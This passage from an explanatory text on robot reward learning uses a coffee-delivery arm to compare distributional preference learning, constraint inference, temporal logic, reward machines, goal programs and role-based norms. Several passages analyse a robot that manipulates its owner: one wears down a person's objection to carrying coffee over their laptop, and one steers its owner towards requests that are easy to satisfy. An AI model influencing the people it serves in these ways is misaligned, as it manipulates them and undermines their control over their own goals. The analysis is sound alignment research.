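A reward learned from these comparisons will favour the path beside the laptop, although 60% of answers prefer the path over it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general result. If a robot fits the usual two-option formula to unlimited answers, with every pair equally common, the learned reward ranks options by their average win rate. This is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule. (Their version also counts each option as winning half the time against itself, which changes the scores to 63% and 57% but not the order.)

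Hidden context is anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. It can be a person's identity, their mood, or something in the room that the robot can't see. One person who is in a hurry on 60% of days would produce the same table.

The fitted formula also gets the individual comparisons wrong. It predicts that people choose the path beside the laptop over the direct one 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If the robot had never asked about the detour, it would have ranked these two paths the other way around. So the learned reward can depend on which other options the designer included.

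Favouring the compromise may still be the right decision. Suppose the direct path is 1 point better than the compromise for the 60% and 5 points worse for the 40%. The compromise is then better by 1.4 points on average. If the direct path is instead 3 points better for the 60% and only half a point worse for the 40%, the direct path is better by 1.6 points on average. The comparisons would be identical in both cases, because they show which path people prefer but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. Under mild conditions, standard preference learning recovers that ranking when the hidden context affects every option in the same random way.

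They give the example of a chatbot that helps students with college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that don't mention Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone in the 60% group falsely ranked the path beside the laptop last, its average would fall to 40%, and the direct path would win with 60%.

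### Keeping the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version learns an average μ and a spread σ for each option, and predicts

P(a over b) = F( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. For the shared robot, this can fit all three comparisons almost exactly. The direct path gets the highest average and a wide spread, while the other two paths get narrow ones. The robot can then see that people disagree about the direct path, and a cautious robot would choose the compromise.

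The researchers tested this on chatbot data in which people had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained reward models on both sets without labelling which was which, then checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was designed to elicit harm. The ordinary model did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when it used average scores, and 13.4% when it penalised answers with uncertain scores. With that penalty, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. In a home, penalising uncertainty could mean that the robot avoids anything that even a few people dislike.

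A spread doesn't show which people agree with each other. In 2021, Vivek Myers and colleagues instead treated the data as coming from several reward functions, each with its own share of the answers:

P(answer) = Σ αₖ · P(answer | Rₖ),

where αₖ is the share that comes from the reward function Rₖ. They called this multimodal reward learning. It uses rankings of several trajectories, because anonymous comparisons of two can hide the groups completely. Suppose half of a household ranks the paths over, beside, detour, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every comparison is then a 50:50 split. The same would be true if half ranked them beside, over, detour, and the other half ranked them in reverse. In the first household, nobody's favourite is the path beside the laptop, while in the second it is the favourite of half the people. A few complete rankings would reveal the difference.

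If the robot knows who is answering, it can learn a reward for each person. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* proposes learning a shared set of reward features from everyone, then combining them with different weights for each user. The model's error depends on both the number of people who provided training data and the number of examples. This approach should help most when people disagree a lot.

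Mixing people's data can also make a robot that copies demonstrations perform worse. In *Interactive Learning in the Era of Large Models*, Sadigh describes a policy that succeeded 14% of the time when trained on one person's demonstrations, and 7% when the researchers added a second person's. Her group responded by filtering out incompatible demonstrations and showing new demonstrators whether their actions fit the existing data. This is sensible if the two people just use different techniques, but if they want different things, the robot learns the first person's preference and the second person is expected to go along with it.

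### When the situation changes what matters

Sometimes the robot can observe the context, such as whether a mug is empty. People usually care less about keeping an empty mug away from a laptop. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that such context changes how much a feature matters to a person but not the person's priorities. They replace each feature φᵢ(s) with a calibrated feature φᵢ′(φᵢ(s), s), which a neural network computes from the original feature and the rest of the state.

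In an invented example, the calibrated closeness to the laptop is the ordinary closeness multiplied by how full the mug is, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). The person's weights are −1 on path length and −2 on calibrated closeness. Of the two paths from the opening section, the robot takes the direct one when the mug is empty (a reward of −1.0 against −1.4) and the detour when it is full (−1.6 against −2.6). It switches when the mug is about 29% full. One fixed weight on ordinary closeness couldn't produce both choices.

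A person teaches the robot a calibrated feature by comparing two states and saying in which one the robot respects that feature better, or that there is no difference. If the feature is distance from a stove, two states with the stove off should count as equal, however close the arm is. The robot then learns how much weight to give each feature from ordinary comparisons, and can reuse the calibrated features for other tasks.

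In simulated tasks with a block, a cup and a utensil, the method needed about a tenth as many reward comparisons as methods that learned a shared representation from several tasks. With five to ten comparisons, the rewards it learned were up to 15% more accurate. Its advantage was smaller when context affected all three features instead of one. The test also favored the method, because the simulated people's rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features.

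Twelve people then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. Even after 25 answers, they rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones, and the ratings levelled off after about 50. Six people had similar preferences about the utensil, while the other six described five different variations. A robot that learned one average rule for everyone would therefore have been wrong for many of them.

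In the simulations, the learned features didn't fully capture that distance stops mattering at some extremes, such as when a stove is off or a cup is empty. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues blame this on random questions, which can miss important situations. As with Masked IRL, the relevant information also has to be in the state. For example, the robot may have no way to tell whether someone is in a hurry.

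### Wants that change

People's objectives also change over time. Suppose the robot starts out considering the two weights on closeness from the opening section, −2 and −0.5, equally likely. The person chooses the detour 20 times in a row, then buys a cheap replacement laptop and chooses the direct path from then on. With β = 1, a robot that assumes the weight never changes needs to see 13 direct choices before it considers −0.5 more likely. A robot that allows a 10% chance of a switch before every choice needs two. But this second robot can never become very confident, and is only 83% sure of the −2 weight after the first 20 choices.

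The robot's own behaviour may also change what the person wants. Suppose they start with a weight of −2, but get used to seeing coffee pass over their laptop and have a weight of −0.5 after ten direct deliveries. If the robot always takes the detour, their weight stays at −2. Over 100 deliveries, the totals depend on which weights the robot uses to judge them:

| Weights used | Always direct | Always the detour |
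|---|---|---|
| The person's weights at the start | −260 | −160 |
| Their weights at the time of each delivery | −152 | −160 |
| Their weights at the end | −140 | −160 |

A robot that maximises the person's reward as it changes will therefore take the direct path and wear down their objection, without anyone having programmed it to manipulate people. Using the person's original weights would avoid this, but the robot would then ignore changes of mind that had nothing to do with its behaviour, such as the one after they bought a cheap laptop.

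*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) compares eight ways to define what a system should maximise when its actions can affect people's preferences. Each one either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be useful. To choose between them, someone has to decide which changes of mind are legitimate, and they can't tell which are legitimate from the person's choices before and after a change.

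## What could represent wants other than a reward function?

Someone might tell the robot arm: "Bring the coffee, never over the laptop, hurry only if I'm late, and use your sense otherwise." A weighted sum of features has trouble expressing "never". With the opening section's weights of −1 on path length and −2 on closeness to the laptop, the robot takes the detour. But if being late changes the weight on length to −4, the direct path scores −5.6 and the detour −5.8, so the robot carries the mug over the keyboard. A larger penalty on closeness doesn't rule this out, because enough of a hurry would still outweigh it.

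### Rules that no path may break

A hard constraint forbids certain states or actions, whatever the robot might gain from them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer such bans from demonstrations. Their robot already knows a simple reward, such as a preference for short paths, and looks for bans that explain why the person didn't just maximise it. For a set of bans C, the probability of a path is

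P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if ξ breaks no ban, and 0 if it does,

where Z(C) adds up exp(R) over all the paths that C allows. Banning attractive paths makes Z(C) smaller and the remaining paths more likely. The best ban therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose three paths lead to the person, and their lengths give them rewards of −5 (over the laptop), −7 (a detour around it) and −9 (over a newspaper at the far end of the table). With no paths banned, the robot expects the person to choose the laptop path 87% of the time and the detour 12%, but the person chooses the detour. Banning the laptop path raises the detour's probability to 88%, and banning the newspaper path as well raises it to 100%.

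The robot needs a reason to stop adding bans, or it will forbid everything the person hasn't done. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the method with a penalty on the number of constraints. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds one ban at a time and stops when the next would reduce the KL divergence between the demonstrated and predicted paths by 0.1 or less, the threshold they settled on. In the example, the laptop ban reduces the divergence by 2.02 and the newspaper ban by 0.13, so the robot would adopt both. It would do so after a single detour, because the measure ignores the number of demonstrations. But a single detour is weak evidence for the newspaper ban, because someone with no objection to the newspaper path would take it only 12% of the time once the laptop path was banned.

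Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. The robot learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor, then inferred bans from the paths around the obstacle. It detected the obstacle, but also inferred bans on three squares outside it. In a simulated test, it missed a ban on a diagonal move away from the goal, because nobody would have made that move even if it were allowed. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends the method to continuous motion, using a pendulum as the example.

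The method can't learn a ban that any demonstration breaks. If the person once carried an empty mug over the laptop, the robot can't infer a ban on crossing it, even if a hundred other deliveries went around. The robot also can't easily distinguish a ban from a strong preference. A 10-point penalty for crossing the laptop explains the detours almost as well as a ban, and the two would lead to different behavior only when the person has a very good reason to hurry.

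Planning with a ban is simple because the robot only has to remove the forbidden actions. If every route crosses the laptop, no plan remains, and the robot has to stop and ask. Any real movement also carries a small risk of an accident, so a designer who wants to ban spills has to decide how small a probability to treat as zero.

### Keeping track of the order of events

Linear temporal logic can express bans, goals and conditions in one formula. The first three parts of the request might become

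G ¬over ∧ F delivered ∧ G (fast → late).

G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". So the formula means that the mug is never over the laptop, it eventually reaches the person, and the arm moves fast only when the person is late.

Writing the formula exposes an ambiguity in the request. "Hurry only if I'm late" doesn't strictly require hurrying, so a robot that dawdles while the person is late still satisfies the formula. If the person also wants the robot to hurry when they're late, the formula needs G (late → fast). The formula also treats a 1.4 m detour and a 14 m detour as equally good, and no part of it represents "use your sense otherwise".

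A reward machine adds scores. It consists of a few modes and a table of the events that move the robot from one mode to another. Here is one for the coffee:

| Current mode | Event | Next mode | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | The gripper picks up the mug | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | The mug reaches the person | Done | 1 |
| Carrying | The mug passes over the laptop | Failed | 0 |
| Carrying | The arm moves fast when the person isn't late | Failed | 0 |

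The robot gets no reward if it reaches the person without the mug, because the order of events matters. Adding the current mode to the robot's state makes the reward Markov, just as remembering the morning's mug solved the two-mug problem in the last section.

The table also reveals flaws in the design. If a lamp blocks the detour, the robot gets 0 whether it waits or crosses the laptop, so it has no reason to wait. Giving the third row a reward of −1 fixes this. But once the robot fails, no further reward is available, so it has no reason to move the mug off the keyboard quickly. A designer can find such flaws by reading four rows, but finding them in a neural network is much harder.

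Robots can learn specifications of this kind from demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry describe a method by Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues that calculates the probability that someone is trying to satisfy a yes-or-no specification, such as doing one thing before another. Suppose a robot starts with a 50% probability that a person requires the coaster to be put down before the mug, and a 50% probability that they don't mind the order. If people who don't mind choose the order at random, five demonstrations in which the coaster comes first raise the probability of the requirement to 97%. But many people who don't mind would use the same order every time out of habit.

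Ma and colleagues note that formal languages can help guarantee safe behaviour but are unintuitive for typical users. A language model could translate the request into a formula, but someone would still have to check the translation. The robot also needs reliable detectors for conditions such as "late", perhaps using the person's calendar.

### Goals as programs

People's goals can be more elaborate than a delivery. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language. Each program describes how to play and how to score, and some also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends. In a simplified version of this notation, the coffee request might include

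`(then (once (agent_holds mug)) (hold (not (over mug laptop))) (once (beside mug person)))`

with one point for each time this sequence occurs. An interpreter turns the program into a state machine, runs it on a recording of someone's actions and gives a score. It therefore works much like a reward machine, but the program is easier to write and its parts are easier to reuse. For example, the middle part would also work for soup.

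The games often used the same structures. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds, and the five most common accounted for 47.5% of all occurrences, but half of the 126 appeared only once. A short list of structures would therefore cover much of what people ask for, but not their more unusual ideas. The games also reflected common sense about objects, since people proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks but not stacking balls.

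The researchers then trained a model to score the human games above randomly altered copies, and used an evolutionary search to generate new games with high scores. One hundred people rated a sample. Generated games of the same general types as the human ones did not differ significantly from them on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Games of new types scored about 1.4 points lower for human-likeness and 1.0 lower for fun, on a five-point scale. The raters didn't agree much with each other, so the lack of a significant difference is fairly weak evidence that the generated games are as good.

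Davidson and colleagues suggest that such a model could help a machine infer goals from behaviour by indicating which programs people are likely to have in mind. They haven't tested this. Their dataset also favours goals that suit programs, since they left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. The same is true of "use your sense".

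The reward code that language models write in systems like Eureka and ROSETTA is also a kind of program. It saves a person from translating what they want into code by hand, but they then have to trust or check the model's code.

### Leaving the request in words

Plain text can express the whole request, including the part about using good sense. Ma and colleagues' system GOOD, for example, keeps a list of possible goals in plain language. A language model interprets the words when the robot has to act, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as sensible.

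The interpretation can be wrong, and a larger model doesn't necessarily make fewer mistakes. Ma and colleagues tested the step that assigns probabilities to goals. They used the right answer to a multiple-choice question as the person's words, and 20 rewordings of the five possible answers as the candidate goals. A model with 8 billion parameters matched the words to the right answer 94.4% of the time, compared with 88.3% for a model with 70 billion.

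Errors matter more if the robot interprets the text repeatedly. If it makes 20 separate decisions per delivery and interprets the request correctly 99% of the time, it will misread the request at least once in about 18% of deliveries. If the request is translated into a formula instead, someone can check the translation once.

A person can easily read the text but can't see how the model will apply it. Even a policy trained to follow instructions may fall back on its usual behaviour, as the microwave test of π0.7 suggested. The robot could show the person its planned path before moving, which would be a better check than repeating the request.

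### Codes that the robot learns

Some preferences are hard to put into words, such as exactly how briskly the arm should move. Losey describes policies that take a code z as well as the current state:

action = π(state, z).

Like a plan in Play-LMP, z is a compressed summary of recorded behaviour. In the simplest version, each value of z stands for a coordinated movement, so someone can make the arm pull open a drawer by pushing a joystick to the right. In a more abstract version, one part of z represents the task and another represents the style, and the person selects both by clicking on a display.

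A coffee robot might offer a range of styles from careful to brisk, and the person could choose one in seconds. But no part of the code for a style has to represent the rule "never over the laptop". The careful style may avoid the laptop only because the demonstrators did when it was in its usual place. A point halfway between two safe styles isn't necessarily safe either, just as the average of a route to the left of the laptop and a route to the right can pass over it. The person can check whether a style is safe only by watching the robot or a simulation.

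Losey's group has also used words to make learned codes less opaque. In a system from 2025, the teacher uses language and physical markers during demonstrations to indicate what matters, such as the cup and the coffee machine. The robot then learns which parts of its code to focus on, but the resulting policy still isn't a set of rules that someone can check.

### Are preferences the right thing to represent?

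A formula or a program may still represent what one person prefers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are often the wrong starting point, for three main reasons.

People's preferences may be incomplete. In the last section's example, someone couldn't compare a risk to their laptop with a risk to a guest's hand. Suppose two paths each carry one of these risks, and the person takes each path half the time, so the robot infers that the rewards are equal. If the laptop path then becomes slightly faster, which is worth 0.2 points, a robot using β = 5 predicts that the person will choose it 73% of the time. But the person may still choose each path half the time, because saving a few seconds may not help them compare a laptop with a hand.

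One number per path can't represent this, because both versions of the laptop path would need the same reward as the other path, even though the faster version is better than the slower one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving each option several scores, or a range of values, instead of a single number.

They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options in several ways, weighs those evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. "Hurry only if I'm late" is an instruction about how to weigh them. A robot that records only the final choice may be unable to work out what to do when the reasons change. The robot in an earlier section had this problem when it kept coffee away from every device, although the person just didn't want to disturb their partner.

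Finally, they argue that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, which the people it affects should agree on. Under this view, a household robot should be a good assistant rather than maximise its owner's preferences. It would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and it wouldn't swing hot coffee past a guest just because the owner doesn't mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate AI systems already judge how well a system does its job, rather than what they want for themselves. The same seems true of the people who scored recordings for π0.7.

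*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and finds that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in for them. IEAI (2026), a brief from an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, discusses the criticism that most widely used AI systems assume that acting on people's preferences also means acting on their values.

### Would a richer reward function be enough?

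Much of this can still fit into a reward function. Deleting forbidden actions leaves an ordinary planning problem, a reward machine needs only one extra variable in the state, and a program already produces a score. A model that reads the text can output yes or no, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that rewards can express preferences about the past if the state includes all the relevant history. The expressivity results in the last section also support this, with exceptions such as limits on average risk.

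But a representation that can express anything is hard to learn. If the arm has four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences, and an unrestricted utility function can give each one its own value. One such function, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, rewards only what the person did, so the robot can't use it to decide what to do the next day. The reward machine above has four rows, which leaves the robot far fewer possibilities to consider than a general reward function would. The robot can therefore learn more from each demonstration if the right possibility is among them.

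Incomplete preferences are harder to fit into a reward function, and they also make planning harder. If ten paths have independent random scores on two values, there are on average about three that no other path beats on both values. With three values, there are about five that no other path beats on all three. The robot still has to take one path, ask, or stand still, and if it is bringing someone coffee, standing still makes them wait longer.

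Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen showing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid being exploited if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down. Without this rule, a robot could swap the laptop path for the path past the guest's hand, then swap that for a slightly slower laptop path, and end up worse off than it started. So the gaps needn't make a robot irrational, but the rule doesn't determine which of the five remaining paths it should take.

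Role-based norms need a source too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training assistants on people's judgments of good assistance, but say the assistants would still have to learn each user's preferences. The Cognitive Revolution's *Beyond Preference Alignment*, a podcast interview with Zhi-Xuan, also covers research on agents that infer social norms as explicit rules. Either way, the robot has to learn from imperfect human behaviour. Norms also conflict, for example when a person is late and a guest is sitting beside the only clear route, so the robot needs some way to weigh them.

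The proposal is most useful for what people leave unsaid. A norm against carrying hot drinks over electronics is a sensible default for a robot that knows nothing about its owner. It would be wrong for the person with the worthless laptop, who should be able to override it, but not a norm that protects their guests. A reward learned only from the owner's choices doesn't distinguish between norms the owner should be able to override and norms they shouldn't.

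Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade off their values. Delivering one coffee is probably such a task. Their criticism applies more to a robot that does many jobs for years. If it maximises its total reward across those jobs, it has an incentive to steer its owner towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They suggest treating outcomes under different instructions as incomparable, but acknowledge that it's unclear how to build this at scale.

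A robot could combine several forms, with a ban for the laptop, a reward machine for the order of events, a small reward function to rank the paths that remain, and text for everything else. For the coffee request, they compare as follows:

| Form | What it captures | What a robot can learn it from | Can the person inspect it? | Can the robot plan with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward | Trade-offs between speed and care; "never" only as a large penalty | Demonstrations, corrections, comparisons | Yes, if the features have names | Yes, it ranks every path |
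| Hard constraint | "Never over the laptop" | Demonstrations that never break it, given a known reward | Yes | Yes, but it needs a reward to rank the allowed paths |
| Temporal logic | "Bring", "never" and "only if I'm late" | Demonstrations, given a set of possible formulas | Yes, with training | It can check a plan, but not rank those that pass |
| Reward machine | The same, with a score for each event | Demonstrations, or a designer's table | Yes, if it has few modes | Yes, with the mode added to the state |
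| Goal program | The same, with counts and more complex scoring | So far, descriptions that researchers translate by hand | Yes, by someone who reads code | Yes, by scoring predicted motions |
| Free text | The whole request, including "use your sense" | What the person says | The words, but not how a model will apply them | Only through a model that interprets it |
| Latent code | A style, such as careful or brisk | Many varied demonstrations | Only by watching the result | A policy can follow it, but nothing guarantees the ban |
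| Norms for the robot's role | What most people would mean by "use your sense" | Many people's judgments of good assistance | Yes, if someone writes them down | Only with a way to settle conflicts |
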